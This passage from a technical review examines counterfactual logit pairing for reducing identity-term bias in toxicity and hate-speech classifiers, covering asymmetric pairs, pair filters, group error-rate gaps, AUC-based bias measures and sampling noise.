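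1. Collect labelled comments that contain identity terms, with enough toxic and non-toxic examples of each term to measure error rates. A random sample of a site's comments will usually contain too few. Put half of them aside for a final test.
2. Decide on the largest acceptable pair gap and on how many more toxic comments the site can afford to miss.
3. Train the classifier several times with λ = 0. The variation between runs shows how large a difference has to be before it means anything.
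4. Train with λ = 0.01, 0.05, 0.2, 1 and 5, again several times each. These values suit absolute logit differences averaged over the swapped versions. If the code adds up 34 differences instead, divide the values by 34. Draw a new swapped version in every pass through the data, as *An Effective, Robust and Fairness-aware Hate Speech Detection Framework* (2024) does, so that the network sees more of the possible swaps.
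5. For each λ, measure the pair gap for training terms and held-out terms, the AUC on comments with identity terms, and the error rates at the site's threshold.
6. Check that the scores have not simply shrunk. Suppose the baseline has a pair gap of 0.14 and average scores of 0.70 for toxic and 0.10 for non-toxic comments. If a network with CLP has a gap of 0.07 but its averages are 0.35 and 0.05, the gap has halved only because every score has.
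7. Take the smallest λ that meets the limit on the gap. With the results of Garg and colleagues and a limit of 0.01, this would be λ = 1, since going to λ = 5 gains only another 0.005. If that value breaks the limit on missed toxic comments, a larger λ is unlikely to help, and it is better to look for pairs that should not have equal scores.
8. Choose the threshold again, because CLP shifts the scores, and run the final test once on the comments put aside at the start.

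## Excluding pairs that should not be scored alike

CLP works as intended only if both texts in a pair should get the same score. Garg and colleagues use the term "asymmetric" for pairs that should get different scores, such as "That's so gay" and "That's so straight". A developer can leave these pairs out of training, but first someone has to find them among many thousands of automatically generated pairs.

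Swapping the identity term in a comment can change the score it should get. In "That's so gay", the term is itself the insult. Other attacks depend on what people say about a particular group. *Improving Counterfactual Generation for Fair Hate Speech Detection* gives the example of a post telling Mexicans to go back to their countries, which is still hate speech if "Hispanics" replaces "Mexicans" but not if "women" does. A swap can also change the tone. Dorner and colleagues found that people often accepted treating a comment beginning "You boys don't go fishing" differently from a version beginning "You Hindus", since addressing people by their religion can sound mocking.

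### Who pays for equal scores

If a classifier must give "That's so gay" and its 34 swapped versions the same score, that score will probably be low, because only the original is a familiar insult and the others look harmless. The classifier then misses the insult, which harms gay readers. Hardly anyone benefits, because few people write "That's so straight". Garg and colleagues therefore warn that requiring equal scores for such pairs can harm the more vulnerable group.

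The network trained with λ = 5 missed 83 toxic comments with identity terms that the baseline had caught. One of the authors judged that 27 of these, about a third, had asymmetric swapped versions, so even excluding every asymmetric pair might not recover the other 56. The network also caught 20 toxic comments that the baseline had missed, none of them asymmetric.

People disagree more about insults that rely on stereotypes. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) argue that assuming a Muslim is a terrorist does more harm than assuming the same of an atheist. A site might want to remove comments of both kinds, but they point out that relative harm still matters because moderators mostly decide how far to escalate a comment. They acknowledge that this is a value judgement others may reject.

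They also reviewed 37 fairness tests for language models and found that 32 reward a model for ignoring differences between groups. The review left out tests of hate speech detection, so it offers little direct evidence about toxicity classifiers. But sites now use language models as moderators, and telling these models to be fair can make them worse at recognizing such differences. In late 2024, Wang and colleagues added four such instructions to questions about when groups differ, including which of two remarks would do more harm. The three large models they tested did worse in nearly every case.

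Many hateful sentences deserve the same score whichever group they name, as in the HateCheck templates that Wang and Song used. They found that GLM-5.3-Flash classified "I really am just going to murder that woman" as not hateful but the same threat against a trans person as hateful. Excluding every toxic pair would leave errors like this one uncorrected.

### Pairing only non-toxic comments

Garg and colleagues tried applying the penalty only when raters had marked the original comment non-toxic. They give two reasons. First, if a comment is toxic only because of the group it names, most swaps make it harmless, so a penalty on the toxic original would compare it mainly with texts that deserve a lower score. If the original is harmless, only the few swaps that name a vulnerable group can turn it into an attack. Second, people are more likely to write the attack than its harmless counterpart,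 so most asymmetric pairs in real data should start from a toxic comment.

Fryer and colleagues provide some support for this. Their raters judged by majority vote that every word-list swap in their samples of non-toxic comments deserved the same label as the original comment.

However, the test was easy. Fryer and colleagues used only comments that at most 10% of the original raters had called toxic, and they mostly replaced minority terms with majority ones, such as "gay" with "straight". The reverse swap is riskier because it can turn a harmless comment about a majority into an insult to a minority. Garg and colleagues give an exception to this pattern, in which changing "black power" to "white power" can make a harmless comment toxic.

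In training, the rule made little difference. The table shows the pair gap for the training terms on the private forum's comments.

| Model | Non-toxic comments | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.140 | 0.241 |
| Augmentation | 0.127 | 0.155 |
| CLP on all comments, λ = 0.05 | 0.071 | 0.165 |
| CLP on all comments, λ = 1 | 0.007 | 0.010 |
| CLP on non-toxic comments only, λ = 1 | 0.012 | 0.029 |

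The penalty never compared a toxic comment with its swapped versions, yet the gap on toxic comments fell 88%, from 0.241 to 0.029. Some of that reduction is desirable, because many toxic pairs should have equal scores. But a network that scores nearly all toxic pairs alike must also score most of the asymmetric ones alike. Garg and colleagues concluded that the variant was no better than ordinary CLP and did not evaluate it further.

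The network's word embeddings explain the result. With λ = 5 on non-toxic comments only, the average cosine similarity between two identity terms reached 0.81, almost as high as with CLP on all comments. The network uses the same embedding for "gay" in every comment, so if training on harmless comments makes "gay" and "straight" nearly interchangeable, they become nearly interchangeable in insults too.

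A small weight on all comments preserved more of the difference. With λ = 0.05, the gap on toxic comments was still 0.165, but half of the gap on non-toxic comments also remained. No result in the table has both a small gap on non-toxic comments and a large one on toxic comments.

### Keeping only the likelier swaps

*Improving Counterfactual Generation for Fair Hate Speech Detection* chooses pairs by how plausible the swapped text is, whether or not the original is hateful. The researchers use GPT-2 to calculate the log-likelihood of each text from the probability of every word given the words before it:

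log P(x) = Σᵢ log P(xᵢ | x₀, …, xᵢ₋₁)

They keep a swapped text x′ only if P(x′) ≥ P(x), meaning that GPT-2 finds it at least as likely as the original.

The filter relies on common stereotypes that GPT-2 learned from its training text. GPT-2 should assign a higher probability to a sentence about terrorism when it contains "Muslim" than when it contains most other terms. If the original contains "Muslim", most of the swapped versions are therefore less likely, and the filter drops them. It keeps more of the swaps when a sentence would suit many groups equally well.

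However, the rule excludes a pair only when the swap makes the sentence less likely. If the original is "That's so straight", GPT-2 probably finds "That's so gay" likelier, so the filter keeps the pair. The researchers count this as an advantage for hateful posts, which makes sense because a post that is hateful about an unusual target is probably also hateful about the usual one. But a swap towards a stereotype can turn a harmless post into an insult, and the rule tends to keep such pairs.

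The likelihood of a sentence also depends on how common its words are. Replacing "Taoist" with "American" will make many sentences more likely, whatever their topic, so the filter probably keeps more swaps from rare terms to common ones than the reverse. In an earlier version of the work, *Fair Hate Speech Detection through Evaluation of Social Group Counterfactuals* (2020), Mostafazadeh Davani, Omrani and colleagues found that the typical rank of the original sentence among its swapped versions varied widely from term to term. They attribute this to stereotypes, but word frequency may explain part of it.

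The researchers tested the filter's judgements on posts from Gab that mention exactly one of their 77 terms. The original term gave the most likely sentence in 2.9% of about two million posts. They removed the term from 500 of these posts and asked three annotators to choose it from four options. The annotators were right 74.88% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. This shows that the context of these posts often reveals the group, but a guessable term doesn't make a pair asymmetric. People could easily guess the missing word in "The rabbi spoke to the ___ families", and the sentence is harmless with any group in it.

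A second test was more relevant to CLP. For each of 250 other posts, the annotators saw two swapped versions and chose the one that better preserved the post's likelihood and its status as hate speech or not. They agreed with the filter 63.07% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They agreed with each other quite well (0.71, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so unclear cases don't fully explain the filter's errors. The annotators had not seen these posts before, but they had helped write the paper and knew what the method was supposed to do.

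The researchers then trained BERT on Gab and Stormfront posts to detect hate speech, using different sets of pairs and λ = 0.2. The table shows the F1 scores.

| Pairs used in training | Gab | Stormfront |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain BERT) | 73.30 | 78.52 |
| None, identity terms masked | 71.24 | 70.91 |
| All swaps, non-hateful posts only | 70.02 | 77.62 |
| Swaps within the same category | 62.10 | 80.31 |
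| Swaps with the ten most similar terms | 68.50 | 79.28 |
| Random words in place of identity terms | 66.45 | 80.62 |
| Swaps at least as likely as the original | 73.31 | 81.99 |

The filter did best on both datasets. On Gab, it avoided the drop in performance that every other set of pairs caused, and on Stormfront it raised the F1 score by 3.5 points. Better pairs may not explain all of this. Replacing identity terms with random words, which makes most sentences meaningless, still raised the Stormfront score by 2.1 points, so much of the gain there may come from the penalty itself. The filter also produces fewer pairs and therefore a lighter penalty, though the researchers report that it stayed ahead at other values of λ.

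In the 2020 version, CLP lowered performance even with the filter. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues trained a BiLSTM, an older type of network that reads a text in both directions, on Stormfront. Its F1 score was 53.38 without CLP, 49.60 with the filter and 46.76 with the rule of Garg and colleagues, which uses pairs from non-hateful posts only. In both versions, performance was higher with the filter than with that rule.

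When Bauer and colleagues used the same filter on Dutch posts, it kept about a fifth of the possible swaps. These included grammatical errors and the replacement of "coming out as female" with "coming out as young". A likelihood threshold can evidently pass swaps that a reader would reject.

### Should stereotypical sentences get equal scores?

If the filter works as intended, a classifier trained with it should still respond to the group in sentences where the group matters. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues tested this with StereoSet, a collection of sentences that express stereotypes, by measuring how much the classifier's output changed when they swapped the group. In the 2020 version of their paper, they expected a fair model to show a larger gap on these sentences, since every pair should be asymmetric. The gap instead fell from 0.50 to 0.04, the same value as on neutral templates.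 They acknowledged this and suggested that it was partly because stereotypes are not always hateful.

The 2021 version reversed the expectation and treated a smaller gap on the stereotypical sentences as fairer, on the grounds that a fair model should ignore all these swaps. By that standard the filter did very well, with the gap falling from 2.22 to 0.75 for the Gab classifier and from 0.96 to 0.42 for the Stormfront one. But the argument for the filter was that these pairs do not need equal scores. A classifier that gives them nearly equal scores has the problem that Garg and colleagues found on toxic comments.

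How far apart the two scores in a pair should be depends on the sentence. A sentence that repeats a mild stereotype without abuse should get a low score whichever group it names, so the gap should be small. The gap should be large if the sentence is hateful only when it names a particular group. To judge a classifier, evaluators would have to label each pair as symmetric or asymmetric and measure the two kinds separately.

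It is also unclear what the 2021 figures measure. The main text defines the gap as the absolute difference between logits, but the appendix describes it as the cosine similarity between the classifier's two-number outputs. Cosine similarity rises as outputs become more alike, so lower values would mean less equal treatment. It also cannot exceed 1, but several reported values do. The figures are therefore weak evidence about stereotypical sentences.

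### Asking people which pairs match

Dorner and colleagues asked people which pairs a moderator should treat alike and used the answers to train a filter. They started from Civil Comments and generated 100,000 candidate pairs in three ways:

- Word replacement supplied 42,500 pairs, using a much longer list of terms than the 50 of Garg and colleagues.
- Style transfer supplied another 42,500. A classifier that recognises mentions of a group guided the removal of words until it no longer detected the original group, and a language model then filled the holes with text about a new one.
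- GPT-3 supplied 15,000. It either rewrote a comment to be about a different group or repaired the grammar and logic of a word replacement.

The last two methods can change several words at once and pick up terms that no list contains, but they can also lose the point of the comment. In one comment, the writer was an atheist with no interest in "obnoxious atheists". Style transfer changed the writer to an Indian with no interest in obnoxious Muslims, while GPT-3 dropped the first half and wrote only "I don't care about obnoxious Hindus."

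For the main survey, Dorner and colleagues chose 720 pairs, 240 from each method, that swapped men and women, Christians and Muslims, or Black and white people. For each pair, nine US workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, judged whether it would be unfair for a moderator to delete one comment but not the other.

| Method | Answers calling different treatment unfair | Pairs with a majority for that answer | Answers saying the content stayed almost the same |
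|---|---|---|---|
| Word replacement | 85.9% | 97.5% | 88.1% |
| Style transfer | 85.2% | 96.2% | 79.2% |
| GPT-3 | 83.2% | 93.7% | 78.4% |

Simple word replacement did at least as well as the more elaborate methods. Its main weakness was factual accuracy. For example, it produced text that described Barack Obama as white. The difference between the first two columns shows that a majority vote hides a fair amount of disagreement. In roughly one answer in six, the respondent did not call different treatment unfair, but these answers rarely formed a majority.

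These figures probably understate how common asymmetric pairs are. Dorner and colleagues had planned to include swaps between gay and straight people but produced too few usable pairs, so the survey leaves out the kind of swap in "That's so gay". For a random sample of 500 candidate pairs, which covered many more groups, five workers per pair judged whether the average American would favour equal treatment. The majority said yes for 78.8% of the pairs. The other 21.2% include failed rewrites as well as asymmetric pairs.

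Survey workers could also answer that deleting comment A would require deleting comment B, but not the reverse, which implies that B should score at least as high as A. A modified penalty could apply only when B scores lower, so "That's so gay" could score higher than "That's so straight" without penalty. For training, Dorner and colleagues instead reduced each answer to whether the pair deserved equal treatment.

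### How well the learned filter worked

Asking people about all 100,000 pairs would have been expensive, so Dorner and colleagues trained a BERT classifier to predict the answers. In each of six rounds, they collected answers on about 1,000 pairs whose predicted answers were least certain, for a total of 5,490 labelled pairs. They then asked two more people about each of 500 doubtful pairs that both the first worker and the classifier had labelled as needing equal treatment. For 47% of these pairs, the majority said that the comments did not need equal treatment, so a single answer per pair is unreliable in difficult cases.

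The finished filter was weak. At its ordinary threshold, it kept 95.5% of the suitable pairs but removed only 28.6% of the unsuitable ones. At the strictest threshold, it removed 46.6% of the unsuitable pairs but also removed 13% of the suitable ones, giving a balanced accuracy of 66.7%. If 21.2% of the candidate pairs are unsuitable, the filter lowers their share to about 17% at the ordinary threshold and about 14% at the strictest.

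Dorner and colleagues then trained RoBERTa as a toxicity classifier with CLP at λ = 5. They measured its balanced accuracy on ordinary comments. They also took the pairs in the random sample that people had judged suitable and measured how often the classifier made the same decision on both texts in a pair.

| Pairs used in training | Balanced accuracy | Equal decisions on suitable pairs |
|---|---|---|
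| None | 88.2% | 82.1% |
| Word replacement, 50 terms | 87.1% | 92.8% |
| Word replacement, longer list | 87.2% | 95.8% |
| All candidate pairs | 85.9% | 96.5% |
| Candidate pairs after filtering | 85.9% | 97.4% |
| Candidates plus 10,000 bad pairs | 71.1% | 97.8% |
| Candidates plus bad pairs, after filtering | 79.3% | 98.7% |

CLP made decisions much more consistent but lowered balanced accuracy by one to two points. Filtering the candidates did not clearly help. Accuracy stayed the same, and the rise in consistency from 96.5% to 97.4% is within the margin of error. Filtering also did not help at λ = 125.

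The filter seemed to help when Dorner and colleagues deliberately added bad pairs, each a toxic comment and an unrelated non-toxic one. Average balanced accuracy was 79.3% with the filter and 71.1% without it, but the second figure has a margin of error of 17 points. These pairs are also much easier to spot than "That's so gay" and "That's so straight", so the result is little evidence of how well the filter handles subtle cases.

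A more accurate filter might help more. In a separate experiment, Dorner and colleagues defined only the word-replacement pairs as suitable, which let them simulate filters of any accuracy. At λ = 5, balanced accuracy was 85.6% without a filter, 86.3% with one that was right 75% of the time and 87.5% with a perfect one. When they instead defined swaps within a category such as religion as suitable, even a perfect filter raised balanced accuracy by only one percentage point.

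These results don't show whether filtering protected vulnerable groups. The measure of equal decisions covers only the pairs that people judged suitable, so it would be just as high for a classifier that also treated every asymmetric pair alike. The differences between groups' error rates provide a hint. Filtering lowered the average difference in true positive rates from 15.7 to 11.1 percentage points, but raised the difference in true negative rates from 6.1 to 10.0.

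The choice of which pairs to exclude also depends on who judges them. Dorner and colleagues note that their workers all lived in the United States and were neither experts on hate speech nor the people most directly affected. They recommend collecting judgements from both groups. A majority vote can overrule the few people who recognise an insult to their own group. For a toxicity classifier with a short list of terms, a developer could ask members of each group which phrases turn the group's name into an insult and exclude those phrases by hand.

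### Training on one kind of pair and testing on another

Choosing the training set also involves deciding which kinds of pairs to include, because CLP has limited effect on kinds that the set leaves out. Dorner and colleagues trained classifiers on pairs from each source, using the same number of pairs each time, and tested them on pairs from all the other sources. The table shows how often each classifier made the same decision on both texts of a pair.

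| Pairs used in training | Tested on 50-term swaps | Tested on longer-list swaps | Tested on style transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.4% | 81.3% | 76.7% |
| Word replacement, 50 terms | 98.3% | 89.1% | 86.3% |
| Word replacement, longer list | 93.1% | 98.2% | 90.5% |
| Style transfer | 95.3% | 97.1% | 95.4% |

Training on the 50-term list removed 92% of the unequal decisions on swaps of the same kind but only 41% of those on style-transfer pairs. A developer who tested the classifier only with that list would conclude that the problem was almost solved, although about one style-transfer pair in seven still got different decisions.

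With blindness, which masked the same 50 terms, the classifier made equal decisions on 84.7% of the style-transfer pairs. This was slightly below the 86.3% for CLP, but the difference was within the margin of error.

Style-transfer pairs gave the most even results across the three tests, but they lowered balanced accuracy by 2.5 points, about twice as much as word replacement did. Dorner and colleagues did not test whether this extra loss came from pairs that should not have been scored alike.

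## What happens to each group's error rates

Garg and colleagues also checked whether CLP spreads a classifier's errors more evenly across groups. A group here is the set of comments that contain a given identity term, so a comment containing both "gay" and "Muslim" counts towards two groups, and "gay" and "homosexual" are separate groups. A comment about same-sex marriage that uses no listed term belongs to no group.

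For each term they computed the TPR on the toxic comments and the TNR on the non-toxic ones, with the threshold at 0.5. The TPR gap is the average absolute difference over all pairs of terms. With K terms,

TPR gap = [2 / (K(K − 1))] Σ_{i<j} |TPRᵢ − TPRⱼ|

and the TNR gap has the same form. If the classifier catches 90% of the toxic comments for one term, 80% for another and 60% for a third, the differences are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and the TPR gap is 0.2. The 35 training terms make 595 pairs. Every pair has the same weight, so a term with 20 comments affects the gap as much as one with 2,000.

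*Toward Understanding Bias Correlations for Mitigation in NLP* (2022) summarises error rates by adding up the distance between each group's rate and the overall rate. This total grows with the number of groups, so it is not comparable with an average over pairs of groups.

| Training method | TPR gap | TNR gap |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.082 | 0.084 |
| CLP, λ = 0.05 | 0.078 | 0.058 |
| CLP, λ = 1 | 0.104 | 0.039 |
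| CLP, λ = 5 | 0.112 | 0.041 |
| Augmentation | 0.083 | 0.065 |
| Blindness | 0.114 | 0.039 |

With λ = 1 or 5, CLP cut the gap in true negative rate (TNR) between groups by about half but widened the gap in true positive rate (TPR) by 27% and 37%, respectively. The classifier therefore treated harmless comments about different groups more equally, but its chance of catching a toxic comment depended more on which group the comment named. Blindness had almost the same effect. With λ = 0.05, CLP narrowed both gaps, though the TPR gap only slightly. Garg and colleagues write that augmentation also improved both, but its TPR gap was slightly larger than the baseline's.

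Whether this is progress towards equality of odds depends on how one combines the two gaps. Their sum is smaller than the baseline's for every method, and smallest for CLP with λ = 0.05. But the larger gap rises from 0.084 with no penalty to 0.104 at λ = 1 and 0.112 at λ = 5, so by that measure a heavy penalty makes the classifier less fair.

On comments with identity terms, the models with smaller gaps between counterfactual pairs passed more non-toxic comments but also missed more toxic ones. Garg and colleagues leave the choice between these effects to developers. They do not publish the rates for individual terms, so readers cannot tell which groups lost protection from toxic comments.

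### The toxic comments that CLP missed

The network trained with λ = 5 missed 83 toxic comments that the baseline had detected, and detected 20 new ones. Asymmetric pairs can explain only 27 of the 83 misses, so even if the network recovered all 27, it would still have 56 new misses against 20 new detections. Garg and colleagues do not say what those 56 comments have in common.

Some of these losses may not be due to the penalty. Two networks with identical settings but different random starting points disagree about some borderline comments. Garg and colleagues trained the baseline ten times, so comparing two of those runs would have shown how many such disagreements to expect. If chance produced about as many losses as gains, it could account for at most about 20 of the 83 losses.

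In other cases, the baseline may have correctly flagged an abusive comment only because it was biased against a word in it. In the invented example from the discussion of the penalty, "gay" adds 1.79 to the logit without a penalty and 0.85 with a large one. A mildly abusive comment whose other words give a logit of −1.2 scores 0.64 without the penalty and 0.41 with it. The comment is just as abusive with any other group's name in it, so the pair is symmetric and equal scores are correct. But the classifier stops flagging the comment, because the bias against "gay" had been pushing its score over the threshold.

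Filtering out asymmetric pairs would not bring such comments back, but lowering the threshold might. Only one person judged the asymmetry, and a second reader might have put the number well above or below 27.

### A lower score or a worse ranking

A classifier can miss more toxic comments because all its scores have dropped or because it has become worse at telling toxic comments from harmless ones. Suppose it gives three toxic comments about a group 0.55, 0.70 and 0.90, and three harmless ones 0.10, 0.30 and 0.52. At a threshold of 0.5, it catches all the toxic comments and wrongly flags one harmless one. Now suppose training with CLP lowers all six logits by 1. The toxic comments score 0.31, 0.46 and 0.77, and the harmless ones 0.04, 0.14 and 0.28. At the same threshold, the classifier misses two of the three toxic comments and flags nothing harmless. But the comments are still ranked in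 the same order, and a threshold of 0.3 would classify all six correctly.

A classifier can also produce the pattern in the table just by flagging fewer comments. Suppose it wrongly flags 10% of the harmless comments about one group and 20% of those about another, and misses 10% and 20% of the toxic ones. If a change halves the rates of wrongful flags and raises the miss rates by half, the TNR gap falls from 0.10 to 0.05 and the TPR gap rises from 0.10 to 0.15. Both error rates are still twice as high for the second group as for the first.

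A simple control would be to raise the baseline's threshold until it passes as many harmless comments as the CLP network, then compare the gaps in error rates between groups. This would separate a real change in how the classifier treats groups from the effect of a higher threshold. Garg and colleagues report the error rates only at a threshold of 0.5.

The results for blindness suggest that score levels don't fully explain the change. The blind network's neutral token scored far higher on its own than identity terms did under CLP, yet the two networks had nearly the same TNR and TPR gaps. Neither network can easily distinguish which group a comment names, and the loss of that information probably accounts for much of the change.

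### Measures that need no threshold

Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, object to measuring gaps at a single threshold, because sites apply many different thresholds to the same scores. They propose three versions of the AUC that each compare comments naming a group against the rest of the data, the "background".

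| Measure | Toxic comments from | Non-toxic comments from | Meaning of a low value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | The group | The group | The classifier confuses toxic and harmless comments about the group |
| BPSN AUC | The background | The group | Harmless comments about the group outscore toxic comments elsewhere |
| BNSP AUC | The group | The background | Toxic comments about the group score below harmless comments elsewhere |

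In the example with six comments, the subgroup AUC is 1 before and after CLP, which shows that the extra misses come from the threshold. If CLP had made "That's so gay" indistinguishable from a harmless use of the word, the subgroup AUC would have fallen, and no threshold could have eliminated all the errors.

A site normally applies one threshold to all its comments, so a high subgroup AUC is not enough. Lowering the threshold to catch more toxic comments about gay people also flags more harmless comments about everything else. The BNSP AUC measures how serious this conflict is. If it stays high after CLP, some threshold catches most toxic comments about the group without flagging many harmless background comments.

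Borkan and colleagues add a measure of how far a group's scores have shifted, the average equality gap. For toxic comments it is

½ − P(a random background comment scores higher than a random comment about the group)

where both comments are toxic. A second version uses two non-toxic comments. The value runs from −0.5 to 0.5, with 0 meaning no overall shift and positive values meaning that the group's comments score higher. CLP should bring the non-toxic version closer to 0 for a term such as "gay". If the toxic version drops well below 0, toxic comments about the group now score lower than toxic comments in general.

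They tested these measures on two versions of Jigsaw's Perspective classifier, using template sentences. For "homosexual", the older version had a subgroup AUC of 0.98 but a BPSN AUC of 0.43. Among sentences containing the word, it separated toxic from harmless ones almost perfectly, but in 57% of comparisons it scored a harmless one above a toxic background sentence. The newer version, which Jigsaw trained with the balancing method of Dixon and colleagues, had a BPSN AUC of 0.91.

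The average equality gap for non-toxic sentences with "homosexual" fell only from 0.50 to 0.45. A non-toxic sentence containing the word therefore still scored higher than a non-toxic background sentence about 95% of the time, though usually not by enough to score above a toxic one. A site could still flag many of these sentences if it set a low threshold, but might flag hardly any with a high one.

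*An Empirical Investigation of Learning from Biased Toxicity Labels* (2021) points out that the subgroup and BPSN AUCs tend to rise with the overall AUC, so an improvement may mean only that the classifier has become more accurate for everyone. In its comparison, fine-tuned models did best on accuracy and both AUCs but not on the average equality gap for non-toxic comments. A developer testing CLP should therefore check whether a group's AUC changed more than the AUC on background comments.

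*On Bias and Fairness in NLP* (2023) compares the AUC within each group and also measures gaps in error rates. Comparing AUCs alone can miss a shift in one group's scores, because two groups can both have an AUC of 0.95 while every score for one is higher than the corresponding score for the other. The paper also averages the rates of several marginalised groups before comparing them with the majority, so a high rate for one group can cancel out a low rate for another.

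An earlier measure, the pinned AUC, is calculated on a group's comments mixed with an equally large random sample of all comments. *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019) found that the pinned AUC does not measure bias properly when the share of toxic comments differs between groups. Such differences are common. In the public set of 1.8 million comments that Borkan and colleagues released, 8% of all comments were toxic, compared with 15% of those about men and 28% of those about homosexuality.

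The choice of threshold can greatly affect a classifier's error rates. Hartmann and colleagues audited five commercial services on ToxiGen, a set of mostly machine-written texts with a lot of veiled hate speech. Perspective, one of the five, had an AUC of 0.83 but missed 75.4% of the hateful texts, while wrongly flagging only 1.2% of the others. If the scores for hateful and harmless texts followed normal curves of equal width, a lower threshold would bring both error rates to about 25%. Most of the misses therefore came from a very high threshold, although with an AUC of 0.83 no threshold would work really well.

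Garg and colleagues did not report any of these measures by group, and their overall AUC is weak evidence about comments with identity terms, so their results do not show how many of the missed comments a new threshold would recover. Dorner and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that the threshold is not the only problem. They weighted toxic and non-toxic comments equally in training, which makes 0.5 a sensible threshold for balanced accuracy. Training on swaps from the 50-term list still lowered balanced accuracy by 1.4 points at λ = 5 and 5.9 points at λ = 125. However, the penalty can also shift scores so that 0.5 is no longer the best threshold, so only measures that don't depend on a threshold could settle the question.

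### How much of a gap is chance

Gaps between groups look larger than they are when some groups have few comments. Even if a classifier is equally good for all groups, its measured rates will differ by chance, and taking absolute values turns all those differences into a positive gap. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, prove this for several common summaries of group differences. For the variance of the rates across K groups, the expected result is

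observed variance = true variance + (1/K) Σ σₖ²

where σₖ is the standard error of the rate for group k. Subtracting an estimate of the last term removes the error.

The same reasoning applies to the TPR gap. Suppose the true TPR is 0.8 for every term and each term occurs in 30 toxic comments. Each measured rate then has a standard error of 0.073, and chance alone produces an average gap of 0.082, the same as Garg and colleagues measured for their baseline. With 300 toxic comments per term, the average gap from chance would be 0.026. Garg and colleagues do not give the number of comments per term, so it is unclear how much of their measured gap reflects real differences between terms. Averaging ten training runs doesn't remove this sampling error, because every run uses the same test comments.

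Comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable than any single gap, since much of the chance error affects all the models alike. But the amount of chance error also depends on the TPR. With 30 comments per term, if the true TPR fell from 0.8 to 0.7 for every group, the expected gap would rise from 0.082 to 0.094, even though the classifier would treat the groups as evenly as before. That rise is two fifths of the increase that Garg and colleagues found at λ = 5.

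Resampling the test comments, a common way to get a margin of error, adds chance variation to what is already in the sample. Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups with identical true performance and drew 1,000 datasets. None of the ordinary 95% intervals for the variance between groups contained the true value of zero. After a correction for both sources of chance variation, over 99% did. For a classifier that predicts people's incomes, the ordinary intervals indicated that the true positive rate differed by race and by age, but the corrected ones included zero.

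### Group results with the likelihood filter

*Improving Counterfactual Generation for Fair Hate Speech Detection* reports how much error rates varied across its 77 identity terms, using the standard deviation in percentage points rather than the average difference between pairs. The TPR and TNR columns below come from posts held back from training, together with swapped versions of posts. The last column for each dataset gives the spread of the false positive rate on 500 New York Times articles per term, which the researchers assumed contained no hate speech.

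| Pairs used in training | Gab: TPR | Gab: TNR | Gab: news articles | Stormfront: TPR | Stormfront: TNR | Stormfront: news articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain BERT) | 38.3 | 23.0 | 6.6 | 40.8 | 25.3 | 11.5 |
| None, identity terms masked | 39.0 | 20.3 | 2.5 | 43.4 | 25.9 | 8.3 |
| All swaps, non-hateful posts only | 39.6 | 20.1 | 7.7 | 42.5 | 26.2 | 5.0 |
| Swaps within the same category | 38.4 | 23.2 | 0.2 | 41.8 | 25.4 | 9.8 |
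| Swaps with the ten most similar terms | 38.3 | 23.0 | 3.1 | 40.7 | 30.6 | 3.4 |
| Random words in place of identity terms | 41.3 | 20.4 | 2.7 | 43.7 | 25.8 | 1.6 |
| Swaps at least as likely as the original | 37.5 | 20.5 | 2.4 | 42.8 | 23.1 | 2.0 |

With the likelihood filter, the spread of false positive rates on news articles fell from 6.6 to 2.4 points for the classifier trained on Gab posts and from 11.5 to 2.0 for the one trained on Stormfront posts. With 500 articles per term, chance can explain only about one point. The spread of true positive rates hardly changed, falling from 38.3 to 37.5 points for the Gab classifier and rising from 40.8 to 42.8 for the Stormfront classifier. As in Garg and colleagues' experiment, the benefit was much clearer for harmless texts than for hateful ones.

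Better pairs explain at most part of the benefit. Pairing posts with versions that contain random words instead of other identity terms lowered the spread on news articles to 1.6 for Stormfront, slightly below the filter's 2.0. On Gab, swaps within a category nearly eliminated the spread, but that classifier also had by far the lowest F1 score. A classifier that flags almost no news articles has a small spread regardless of what it has learned about groups. The paper does not give the average false positive rates, which would show whether this happened.

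The figures for true positive rates are too noisy to support a conclusion. The largest possible standard deviation for rates between 0 and 100 is 50, reached when half the terms have a rate of 0 and half have 100. Values around 40 therefore mean that the classifiers caught nearly all the hateful posts for some terms and almost none for others. This can easily happen when a term has only a few posts. The Stormfront data contain 1,196 hateful posts, so a fifth of them is about three per term across 77 terms. The swapped versions increase that number, but the paper does not report how many there were or how they were labelled.

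Bauer and colleagues found that group fairness improved greatly after counterfactual augmentation of their Dutch classifier. They compared seven categories of terms, such as religion and age, using the equalized odds difference, usually the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates. This difference fell from 0.53 to between 0.11 and 0.36, depending on the generator, and was lowest with the likelihood filter.

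Yet swaps in toxic templates changed the retrained models' predictions more often than the baseline's. Both results can hold because the baseline's worst problem was on harmless templates, where swaps affected its predictions a lot for ideology and sexuality but hardly at all for age. Augmentation removed that problem, so the larger gap shrank even though results on toxic templates had become less even. Comparing whole categories also hides differences within them, for example between Moroccans and Belgians, who both fall under nationality.

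### What each error costs

Wrongly removing comments about a group makes the group harder to discuss and can drive its members away. Hartmann and colleagues cite research on disabled creators who began to censor themselves or left after platforms removed their posts about disability. Wrongful removal also affects people who answer hate speech, since their replies often repeat its words. When a site misses an attack, the people it targets have to read it, and some stop trusting the site or leave.

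CLP seems better suited to reducing wrongful removals than missed attacks. Hartmann and colleagues examined samples of the services' errors and traced between 6% and 27% of the wrongful flags, depending on the service, to an identity term in an otherwise neutral sentence, which is the kind of error the penalty targets. Among the missed attacks, 19% to 28% were veiled hate speech without slurs or other obvious signs. The group's name may be one of the few clues a classifier has in such comments, so a penalty that makes the name count for less could cause more misses.

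Avoiding every miss is not a reasonable aim either. In a set of 400 ToxiGen texts about Jewish people, half of them toxic, Google's moderation service flagged 385. It therefore missed at most 15 toxic texts but wrongly flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones.

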